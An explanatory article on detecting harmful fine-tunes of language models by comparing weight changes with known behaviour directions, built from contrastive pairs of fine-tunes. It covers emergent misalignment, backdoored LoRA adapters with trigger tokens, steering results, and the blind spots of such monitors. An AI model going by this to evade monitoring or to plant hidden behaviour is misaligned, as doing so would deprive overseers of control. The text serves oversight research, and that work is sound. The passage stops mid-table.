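# Monitoring fine-tuning by comparing weight changes with known behaviour directions

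## What does it mean to compare a fine-tune with a known behaviour?

Weight comparison is a way to check what extra training has done to a language model without asking it any questions. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by running its input through billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in one long round of training and later adjust them in shorter rounds, called fine-tuning, on chosen examples. If someone already knows which change in the weights makes a model more sycophantic, or more willing to answer harmful requests, then anyone who has the weights of a newly fine-tuned model can measure how far they moved in the same direction.

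The first step is to subtract each weight's value before fine-tuning from its value afterwards. These differences form the weight delta, usually written ΔW. A behaviour direction is a direction in the space of possible deltas that is associated with more or less of a named behaviour.

### From three weights to billions

Suppose a model had only three weights, starting at (0.50, −0.20, 1.00). A developer fine-tunes it on flattering answers and gets (0.52, −0.16, 1.04), so the change in weights, or delta, is (0.02, 0.04, 0.04). That delta can serve as the known direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Someone else then publishes another fine-tune of the same model with weights (0.54, −0.16, 1.02), so its delta is (0.04, 0.04, 0.02). Comparing this fine-tune with the known behaviour means measuring how similar the two deltas are.

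The inner product of two vectors (lists of numbers of equal size) multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0032. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, which comes to 0.06 for both deltas. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = 0.0032 / (0.06 × 0.06) ≈ 0.89

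The cosine runs from −1, for changes in exactly opposite directions, to 1, for changes in exactly the same direction. It is 0 when the changes are at right angles. It depends on the direction of the changes but not their size. Doubling the stranger's delta leaves the cosine at 0.89. Flipping one sign in the original delta, to give (0.04, −0.04, 0.02), lowers the cosine to 0, although every weight has moved as far as before.

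The comparison depends on subtracting the starting weights first. On the raw weights, the stranger's model and the version with the flipped sign both score above 0.99 against the flattering model, because all three still consist mostly of the same starting values.

A real model has billions of weights, stored in hundreds of matrices, but the method is much the same as with three numbers. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the entries of every matrix's delta in one long vector. The entries can go in any order, as long as it is the same for both models. The inner product of two such vectors equals the sum of the inner products for each matrix, so it can be computed without building the long vectors. Bao and colleagues usually compare only the query and value matrices, which help determine how each word in a text draws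 on the earlier ones.

### LoRA

Many fine-tunes never touch the big matrices directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the starting matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product supplies the change:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA, so that ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, while A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is small, commonly 8 or 16, and α is a fixed scaling factor. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) explains that the number of trainable values per matrix falls from d_in × d_out to r(d_in + d_out). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 values instead of almost 16.8 million.

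*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the thin matrices could hold. LoRA also worked better when applied to all the layers than to the attention matrices alone, which include the query and value matrices. When it is applied to all the layers, a monitor that checks only the query and value matrices covers only part of the change.

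Training starts with B at zero, so the delta, (α/r)BA, is also zero, and everything in it by the end comes from the fine-tune. Comparisons between fine-tunes have to use the product BA rather than the stored B and A, even though those are the files people share. Bao and colleagues show that for any invertible r-by-r matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged. For example, changing the sign of both matrices has no effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Two adapters (the usual name for a trained pair of B and A) could therefore make identical changes to a model while the cosine between their stored numbers was −1. The full product never needs to be computed, because the inner product of two LoRA deltas reduces to multiplications that yield only small r-by-r matrices.

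### Adding and subtracting behaviour

People did arithmetic on weight deltas before anyone proposed using them for monitoring. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the delta of a single fine-tune a task vector and added multiples of it to a model: θ_new = θ + λτ, where θ is the weights, τ is the task vector and λ is a scaling number. Setting λ = 1 turns the starting model into the fine-tuned one, while a negative λ moves it away from whatever the fine-tune taught.

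In their best-known test on language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced its toxic output to 0.8% across a thousand generations. The table compares this result with the alternatives they tried. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

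| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract the toxicity task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Train to do worse on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The random-vector row matters most for monitoring because adding a random vector of equal size had no effect, which shows that the task vector's effect came from its direction. Training the model to do worse on toxic text removed the toxicity only by severely damaging the model.

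Ilharco and colleagues also computed cosines between task vectors, but for image classifiers rather than language models. Vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, except when the tasks had something in common, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. During a fine-tune, the vector turned quickly towards its final direction, so it may be possible to catch a bad run partway. All of these comparisons used models with the same architecture and starting weights. Subtracting the weights of models with different architectures is meaningless, because the weights of one have no counterparts in the other.

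A task vector has a weakness as a behaviour direction because it can capture more than the behaviour. The weight change from training on toxic comments captures toxicity, but presumably also the brevity and slang of comment sections and whatever else the training instilled. Fierro and Roger's later work on steering through weights introduced the contrastive weight vector, which is the difference in weights between a fine-tune that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites both this work and the earlier work of Ilharco and colleagues.

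### Emergent misalignment

A developer would think to look for toxicity and flattery, but monitoring has become urgent because of a case where the bad behaviour has no visible link to the training data.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with programming, and the assistant's answer contains a security hole that the user did not request and the assistant does not mention. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints a typical example, in which a script should fetch alerts only from a company's own web addresses. The assistant's code checks each address against a pattern, but the pattern does not fix where the address must end, so a longer address controlled by an attacker can pass. After this training, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.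 Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, on questions unrelated to that data.

How often misaligned answers appear depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on a preregistered set of 48. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish.

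In a control that is directly relevant to weight comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but rewrote the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. However, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper on a related technique, found that models trained on this educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others.

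The two fine-tunes therefore differ in something other than the code, and a useful comparison of weights would have to detect that difference even though the two weight changes probably have much in common.

The control is less reliable than it first appeared. Nadaf repeated the two fine-tunes on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after the plain insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the expected order. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested the educational data with GPT-4.1. Their models looked fine on the standard questions. When the same questions included a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was barely present in GPT-4o,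 at 0.3%.

### Why check without prompts?

A test shows only how a model answers the questions in it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. An instruction to format the reply as a Python string, which resembles the training data, raised the figure to 25%. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. An evaluator who knew about the fish recipes would think to ask about fishing, but would have little reason to with only the finished model.

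That second position is common, since developers publish fine-tuned models without their training data and open repositories hold thousands of adapters. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an adapter, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) give the example of an adapter that prints "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". They argue that running test prompts is too slow for screening at that scale, and of little use when the trigger is unknown.

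Evaluating a model by its answers also takes a lot of computation. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so a second model had to grade 800 answers per evaluation. A developer who wants to know when a run goes bad has to repeat this at every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Nghiem and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps, 13 per run, so grading 800 answers at each would require 10,400 graded answers for a single run. Developers already get the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, without extra work, but it predicts emergent misalignment poorly, missing 102 of 217 dangerous checkpoints.

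Comparing weights doesn't require asking the model any questions, and Bao and colleagues have used such a comparison to pick out models trained to comply with harmful requests. It does require the starting model's weights and a set of known behaviour directions. It can miss a behaviour for which nobody has built a direction just as easily as questioning the model can miss a behaviour nobody asked about.

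### Scoring the check

Any such check gives each fine-tune a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a fine-tune is flagged. The false negative rate is the share of bad fine-tunes that the check misses, and the false positive rate is the share of good ones that it flags. Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor on 468 checkpoints, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Their monitor uses activations, the internal values a model computes while processing text, but the error rates are calculated the same way for a check that uses weights. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 1.8%, and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 2.0%.

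Rates that low can still produce mostly false alarms when dangerous checkpoints are rare. Nearly half of those checkpoints were dangerous. If only 100 in 10,000 were, the same monitor would catch about 98 of them and flag about 198 safe ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

Researchers often compare checks before choosing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose two bad fine-tunes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a bad and a good fine-tune, the bad one scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the check tends to score good cases higher than bad ones.

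Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, it can be high even when a fixed threshold fails. Adding 0.5 to all four scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.45 now flags all four fine-tunes, where before it flagged one bad one and one good one.

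## How is a behaviour direction built from two opposing fine-tunes?

A contrastive weight vector should not include the side effects found in a plain task vector, such as changes in the length or layout of answers, because both fine-tunes learn them and the subtraction removes them.

### The recipe

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, reimplemented Fierro and Roger's recipe as a baseline for a method of their own. They applied it to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and to three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. For sycophancy it goes like this:

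1. Take 20 questions and ten system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Five of the prompts encourage flattery and five discourage it. Pairing every question with every prompt gives 100 combinations on each side.
2. Sample ten answers to each combination, for 1,000 sycophantic and 1,000 honest candidates.
3. Have a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, score each answer from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence. Drop every answer with a coherence score below 50. Of the rest, keep the answers to the flattering prompts that score at least 50 for sycophancy, and the answers to the honest prompts that score less than 50.
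4. Fine-tune two copies of the starting model with LoRA, one on each set of answers.
5. Subtract the honest model's weights from the sycophantic model's. To steer, multiply the difference by a number k and add it to the original model.

The description doesn't specify whether the training examples keep the system prompts. Leaving them out would make more sense, because a model can already flatter when instructed to, and the aim is to train it to flatter without instructions.

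Each copy trains for at most 100 steps. With eight answers per step on one GPU, that covers at most 800 answers, less than one pass through a full set of 1,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is 1e-5. Perin and colleagues trained ordinary task vectors more heavily, with five times the learning rate and five passes through the data. The adapters cover every linear layer and have rank 32 and an α of 16, so the scaling factor α/r is one half. The embedding and output layers, which translate between tokens and the model's internal vectors, train as well.

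Such short training leaves only a small difference between the two copies, which is one reason to scale it up by a factor k. Perin and colleagues tried eleven values of k from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 70. For sycophancy, they chose 4 for Llama and 10 for Qwen, and for hallucination, 6 and 18. A monitor doesn't need k, because cosine similarity ignores length. But trying different values also shows whether the direction changes behaviour at all, so a team that skips this step is relying on an untested vector.

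The starting weights θ₀ cancel out, because (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋. With LoRA, the subtraction has to use the products BA, for the same reason that comparisons do. The difference between two rank-32 changes can have rank up to 64.

### What cancels

Split each delta into a part s that both fine-tunes share, a behaviour part b that points in opposite directions in the two, and noise e that differs from run to run:

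Δ₊ = s + b + e₊

Δ₋ = s − b + e₋

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 2b + (e₊ − e₋)

Subtraction removes the shared part, however large it was, and doubles the behaviour part. If the noise in the two runs is independent and equally large, its typical size grows only by a factor of √2, so the ratio of behaviour to noise rises by about 40%.

In the three-weight model from before, the sycophantic delta might be (4, 1, 0.2) and the honest one (4, −1, 0). The first number represents something the model learned from both fine-tunes, perhaps a chatty format. The second represents sycophancy, and the third is noise. Subtracting the honest delta from the sycophantic one gives a contrastive weight vector of (0, 2, 0.2). Now suppose there are two unknown fine-tunes of the same model. One is harmless and was trained on chatty cooking tips. The other is suspicious because it contains as much sycophancy as the sycophantic reference.

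| Unknown fine-tune | Delta | Cosine with sycophantic delta | Cosine with contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (4, 0, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Suspicious | (4, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Comparing the two fine-tunes with the sycophantic delta barely separates them, because the chatty format makes up most of all three deltas. A monitor using that delta as its reference would flag the harmless fine-tune on cooking tips. The same fine-tune scores near zero against the contrastive vector.

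The suspicious fine-tune scores only 0.24 because the subtraction removes the format change from the reference but not from the delta being inspected. That delta has a length of about 4.1 and its sycophancy component is 1, so it would score 0.24 even against a noiseless reference. Subtracting the average of the two reference deltas, (4, 0, 0.1), from each unknown delta first would change the scores to 0.98 for the suspicious fine-tune and 0.10 for the harmless one. This helps only if the unknown fine-tune has about the same format change as the reference pair, and a stranger's adapter may well not have it.

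### Is the shared part real?

Any two vectors fit the equations above if s is their average and b is half their difference, so the fit is not evidence that b is the behaviour. Whether it is depends on what training does, and there is some theory about that.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, analyse full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset and one epoch is a single step. After that step, a task vector equals −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applied to two opposing fine-tunes, this gives

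Δ₊ − Δ₋ = −η(∇L₊ − ∇L₋)

The loss is the negative log-probability of the training answers, so the contrastive vector points in the direction that makes sycophantic answers more likely relative to honest ones. Any change that would raise the log-probability of both equally cancels exactly.

After the first step, the two copies have different weights, so their gradients no longer share an identical part and the cancellation becomes approximate. How fast it degrades has to be measured. On image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues found that gradients over the first five epochs kept a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

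They also note that the theory does not strictly cover the Adam family of optimisers, which nearly everyone, including Perin and colleagues, uses for language models. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so early in training most weights move by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients. If the shared part of a weight's gradient is larger than the behavioural part, both copies at first move that weight in the same direction by about the same amount, and subtracting one copy from the other removes the behavioural signal along with the shared change. The remaining signal would then be mostly in weights where the behavioural part is larger.

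*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) derives a shared part plus noise in the weight changes (deltas) from repeated runs of a single task. LoRA runs on one model and one dataset start with different random values in A but have the same initial gradient g. In a simplified model of training that keeps g fixed, every run moves some distance along −g. If μ is the average of the deltas after scaling each to length 1, the expected cosine between the deltas of two independent runs is |μ|², which is above zero. The proof does not extend to the end of a real Adam run, and individual pairs can have a negative cosine.

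The shared part can also be tiny. *Mostly Reading* (2026) examines 150 adapters, each trained on a different document, and reports a mean cosine of 0.0066 between pairs, which is very small but far above the value for random adapters. If one common component explains that figure, it accounts for about 8% of each delta's length (the square root of 0.0066), compared with nearly all of the length in the three-weight example. Sycophantic and honest answers to the same 20 questions presumably have much more in common than two unrelated documents do. Still, the advantage of a contrastive vector over a plain task vector must vary from case to case, because there is little to cancel when the shared part is small.

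### When it fails to cancel

If the two datasets differ in something besides the behaviour, their shared parts don't fully cancel, and the difference s₊ − s₋ stays in the vector. Suppose the honest answers in the example were less chatty, and the honest delta was (3, −1, 0). The contrastive vector becomes (1, 2, 0.2). Its cosine with the harmless cooking fine-tune rises from 0.01 to 0.45, and its cosine with the suspicious one rises to 0.65. A threshold chosen for the clean vector would now flag both fine-tunes.

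This problem is well known for directions built from activations. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between contrasting prompt sets, and any of them can end up in the direction. With weights, if the flattering answers are shorter, the vector also contains whatever makes a model stop sooner, and harmless fine-tunes on short answers will resemble it. Similarly, if one set has harder questions, part of the difference between the two copies will reflect how a model handles hard questions.

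Perin's version of the recipe guards against much of this. Both sets answer the same questions, and the model writes all the answers itself, so neither copy has much new style to learn. But the judge filters each set separately, which could let a mismatch back in. When system prompts called for sycophancy, Llama's answers to the evaluation questions averaged 92 out of 100 and Qwen's only 65, so the filter probably removes many more of Qwen's flattering answers than of its honest ones. Questions that Qwen tends to answer honestly even when prompted to flatter would then be common in the honest set and rare in the sycophantic one.

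The other setting is early stopping. Perin and colleagues evaluate each copy every 20 steps, stop if two evaluations in a row show no improvement, and go back to the best checkpoint. If one copy ended at step 60 and its opposite at step 100, the shared part would be larger in the copy that trained longer. Training both for the same fixed number of steps avoids this. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three pairs of honest and sycophantic versions of a small model, Gemma 3 270M, for 545 steps each.

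In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reimplemented the method for refusal and matched their data even more closely. They fine-tuned both copies on the same harmful requests, about 700 per category. One copy learned to begin its reply with a refusal and the other to begin by complying, and the loss counted only those opening words. The two training sets therefore differed in almost nothing except the behaviour. But both contained only harmful requests, so the data doesn't distinguish refusing harmful requests from refusing everything. The refusing copy also learns a general tendency to refuse, which the complying copy lacks, so that tendency remains in the direction after subtraction.

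Kasliwal and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B fit this reading. A plain fine-tune on refusals alone made the model refuse 99.8% of crime requests and 57.0% of harmless ones. When they instead added the contrastive vector at a strength that produced 99.2% refusal on crime, the model refused 42.0% of harmless requests, a moderate gain. For health requests, the vector did slightly worse than the plain fine-tune, with 89.2% of harmless requests refused against 83.4%, at about 99% refusal of the harmful ones in both cases. The subtraction itself therefore improved selectivity little at similar refusal rates on harmful requests. Selectivity was much better at lower vector strengths, but the plain fine-tune as they ran it had no adjustable strength.

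Subtraction can also remove too much. The honest set may contain answers with sycophancy scores as high as 49, and any flattery the model learns from them is subtracted from the vector. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar problem with activations. The direction was built by subtracting a fine-tuned model's activations on neutral prompts from those on prompts that trigger the behaviour. In the study's hardest setting, the behaviour also appeared on the neutral prompts, so the subtraction removed useful signal.

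### Removing what many fine-tunes share

A contrastive pair requires someone to create a fine-tune with the opposite behaviour. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the many unrelated fine-tunes of popular models already in public repositories. The method compares a task vector with a pool of others and subtracts what they all have in common.

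They work on one weight matrix at a time. Singular value decomposition writes its delta as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the layer's output that the delta can affect. The projection P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and deletes the rest. Chaining the projections of all the task vectors, P₁P₂…Pₖ, leaves a vector nearly unchanged only if every one of the fine-tunes can affect that direction. Damirchi and colleagues look for eigenvectors of the chain, which are vectors that it only rescales, and treat those with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. With two task vectors, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between matching directions, so the threshold allows a mismatch of about 23 degrees. With the shared directions as the columns of a matrix Z,

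W_shared = ZZᵀW

W_unique = W − W_shared

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on toxic text. The pool included models trained on physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. Subtracting the plain toxic task vector lowered the model's score on the ToxiGen toxicity benchmark only from 79.1 to 73.1, while its average on four general tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting the unique part lowered the toxicity score to 32.1 and kept the general average above 34. The general scores fell most when the pool contained just two chat models and least when it contained every available model.

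That is good evidence that a plain task vector includes changes unrelated to the behaviour, and that other people's fine-tunes can help remove them. But as a way to build a reference for monitoring, the method has some weaknesses that the toxicity test would not reveal. It treats the slang in toxic comments as unique to the toxic model unless another model in the pool also learned it, whereas a matched set of polite comments in the same slang would cancel it. It can also treat part of the toxic behaviour as shared, because the pool contained two uncensored chat models that may also be willing to be offensive. The chain uses only output directions, so two fine-tunes that respond to quite different inputs can still appear to overlap. It also needs low-rank deltas. A square delta of full rank can affect every output direction, which makes P the identity matrix and everything shared, so the delta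 of a fully fine-tuned model would first have to be reduced to its largest components.

### A direction without fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues were after something cheaper, a weight change that needs no training at all. They call it a training-free task vector. It starts from the same filtered answers as the contrastive recipe, but instead of training on them they run them through the model and record its activations. The average over sycophantic answers minus the average over honest ones gives a steering vector, which they scale to length 1 and write as s̄. For a weight matrix W with singular value decomposition W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the edit is

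ΔW = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

Here μ is the average input that the matrix receives on those answers, the vᵢ are perpendicular input directions, and the singular values σᵢ measure how strongly W responds to each. The sign is 1 or −1. The edit has rank one, so it can only push the output along s̄, whatever the input. The modified matrix is W plus α times the edit, with α between 0.01 and 0.05.

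For example, let W be a 2 by 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let μ = (1, −2) and s̄ = (0, 1). The entries of μ are positive and negative, respectively, so q = (3, −1), and ΔW has a first row of zeros and a second row of (3, −1). Multiplying μ by ΔW gives (0, 5), which is in the direction of s̄.

Perin and colleagues prove three properties:

- Size: the squares of the entries of ΔW add up to the same total as those of W, which is 10 in the small case. An α of 0.05 therefore means a change 5% as large as the matrix itself, in whichever layer.
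- Direction: on the average input, the edit moves the output by c·s̄ with c = Σᵢ σᵢ|μᵀvᵢ|. This is never negative, because the signs in q turn every term positive. Adding the edit cannot push the average input the wrong way.
- Linearity: adding the edits for two traits gives the same matrix as one edit built from the sum of their steering vectors. This is exact only if both use the same μ. In practice Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately for each trait, so it holds approximately.

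The edit changes behaviour about as well as the contrastive vector. For monitoring, however, real fine-tunes must also move the weights in a similar direction, and the edit's design doesn't guarantee that. The smallest change to W that moves the output for μ along s̄ is a multiple of s̄μᵀ. In the small case, that change has a cosine of only 0.71 with the edit, even though both have the same effect on the average input. The q in the formula comes from the singular values of the original matrix, and there is no particular reason to expect a fine-tune to follow them.

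The construction also needs a matrix whose output goes straight into the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Perin and colleagues apply it to the output matrices of the attention layers. Many adapters change only the query and value matrices and leave the output matrices unchanged, so they have no overlap with the edit, however sycophantic they make the model.

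## Does adding or subtracting the direction change behaviour as intended?

In published tests, adding or subtracting the direction mostly changes behaviour as intended. Adding a sycophancy vector greatly increases how much a model flatters users, and subtracting it greatly reduces the flattery, even when the model is instructed to flatter. But some vectors also destroy the model's ability to do arithmetic, and a vector that steers behaviour well may not match the fine-tunes a monitor has to detect.

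### Adding the direction

Perin and colleagues made the fullest comparison, using the same Llama and Qwen models from which they had built their vectors. They asked each edited model 20 questions and sampled ten answers to each, so each score in the first table averages 200 answers. GPT-4.1 mini again judged the answers. Where a method had an adjustable strength, they tuned it subject to the same minimum coherence score of 70.

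Besides the contrastive vector, they tested a plain task vector, their own training-free edit, and activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Trait score after adding | Unedited | Activation steering | Training-free edit | Plain task vector | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 14.06 | 63.26 | 95.62 | 90.67 |
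| Llama, hallucination | 17.03 | 61.51 | 98.55 | 94.54 | 99.09 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.60 | 63.86 | 94.64 | 89.55 | 87.13 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 8.58 | 61.96 | 74.45 | 65.64 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.46 | 88.96 | 99.80 | 73.98 | 99.96 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.35 | 90.46 | 89.78 | 60.13 | 91.02 |

The contrastive vector changes behaviour as intended in all six cases and beats the plain task vector in three. The plain task vector's scores probably show only that training a model on flattering answers causes it to flatter, because Perin and colleagues list no strength other than 1, which reproduces the fine-tuned model. The contrastive result is more surprising because no training run produced the tested model. Its weights are the original weights plus several times the difference between the weights of two other models.

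GPT-4.1 mini both selected the training answers and graded the results, so the vectors may partly capture what that model labels as flattery. Perin and colleagues also tested their training-free edit, but not the contrastive vector, on an older set of sycophancy tests about users' opinions. Unedited Llama scored 95.25 on the questions about language research, compared with 3.60 on the judge's scale, so the two tests must measure rather different things. Adding the edit raised the language research score to 97.88, and subtracting the edit lowered it to 92.09. On the questions about political opinions, adding the edit slightly lowered the score instead of raising it, from 83.48 to 82.67.

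### Subtracting it

An unedited model rarely flatters on its own, so subtracting the direction would have little flattery to suppress. For the subtraction tests, Perin and colleagues therefore preceded each question with one of five system prompts meant to bring out the trait. Each score is based on 1,000 answers, ten for each of the 100 combinations of prompt and question.

| Trait score after subtracting | Unedited | Activation steering | Training-free edit | Plain task vector | Contrastive vector |
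|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 58.67 | 0.49 | 8.59 | 1.64 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 | 79.13 | 1.85 | 26.02 | 3.26 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 | 53.65 | 14.62 | 32.29 | 24.91 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 12.77 | 0.17 | 24.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 | 38.61 | 0.14 | 33.66 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 | 10.88 | 3.14 | 10.48 | 5.79 |

Here the contrastive vector beats the plain task vector every time, but its strength was tuned to between 4 and 18, which gave it an advantage.

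Suppression is weaker evidence than amplification that a vector represents a behaviour. A badly damaged model would stop flattering users, so many harmful changes to the weights would lower the sycophancy score, but very few would raise it from 4 to 87. Perin and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same size, which would have shown how much of the suppression comes from damage. Damage is unlikely to explain the result for Llama's sycophancy vector, because the model's scores on knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

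### Damage to other abilities

The knowledge test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the arithmetic test was GSM8K, which has school-level word problems. This table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved when the contrastive vector was added or subtracted at strength k.

| Contrastive vector | k | Unedited | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 4 | 77.10 | 74.45 | 77.18 |
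| Llama, hallucination | 6 | 77.10 | 36.09 | 0.30 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 77.10 | 77.41 | 77.63 |
| Qwen, evil | 14 | 78.54 | 76.72 | 15.69 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 18 | 78.54 | 63.76 | 74.60 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 10 | 78.54 | 63.84 | 80.43 |

With the hallucination vector subtracted, Llama solved almost none of the problems. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.26 to 64.21, perhaps because a damaged model can pick one of four options much more easily than it can write out several steps of working. A high coherence score doesn't rule out this damage either. Qwen with the evil vector subtracted solved 15.69% of the problems but still scored 86.57 for coherence. A team that tests its vectors with only a judge and a multiple-choice exam could miss this damage completely.

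The training-free edit suppressed hallucination in Llama slightly more than the contrastive vector did, and the GSM8K score rose to 78.54. So the loss of arithmetic ability comes from the contrastive vector at this strength, rather than from suppressing hallucination in general. Perin and colleagues don't explain the loss. One possibility is that the non-hallucinating copy learned to say that it doesn't know, and that subtracting six times the difference made the model say so about everything, including arithmetic problems.

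The way Perin and colleagues set the strength, k, probably made the results of subtraction worse. They tuned k for addition and then only flipped its sign, so they didn't look for a k that suppresses hallucination while preserving arithmetic. They also chose the k with the strongest effect above the coherence floor, without considering GSM8K. The GSM8K score of 0.30 was measured at k = 6, and a smaller k might have reduced accuracy much less. Perin and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own. But they searched fairly, trying eleven strengths for the contrastive vector and five for their own edit, and it's hard to see how a bias towards their own method could have produced the vector's good results.

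Other methods fail in the same way. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns an activation direction into small edits of selected parts of the model. When Perin and colleagues reversed its hallucination edit on Qwen, MMLU fell to 24.11, about chance level, and GSM8K fell to 0.80.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a general account of why strong edits do harm. They take a question with two matching answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and compute two numbers from the probabilities P₊ and P₋ that the model gives them:

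preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the first answer from 0.03 to 0.009 and that of the second from 0.01 to 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, because the first answer is now nine times as likely as the second instead of three times. Utility falls from −3.2 to −4.6, because the model is now less likely to give either sensible answer.

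Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight edits, LoRA updates and activation vectors on two models. Preference rose roughly linearly at first and then flattened out, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. They suggest that large edits push activations out of the range that the later layers learned to handle. If so, strengthening an edit past a certain point only adds damage. That fits the pattern in Perin's results, but it doesn't explain why subtracting Qwen's hallucination vector does almost no harm at k = 18 while subtracting Llama's does severe damage at k = 6. Values of k aren't comparable between vectors, because each vector has its own length.

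### Several vectors at once

Contrastive vectors do not reliably act as separate controls. Subtracting two or three together does not always suppress each trait about as well as subtracting its vector alone, and the combined side effects do not always equal the sum of the individual ones.

| Contrastive vectors subtracted | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
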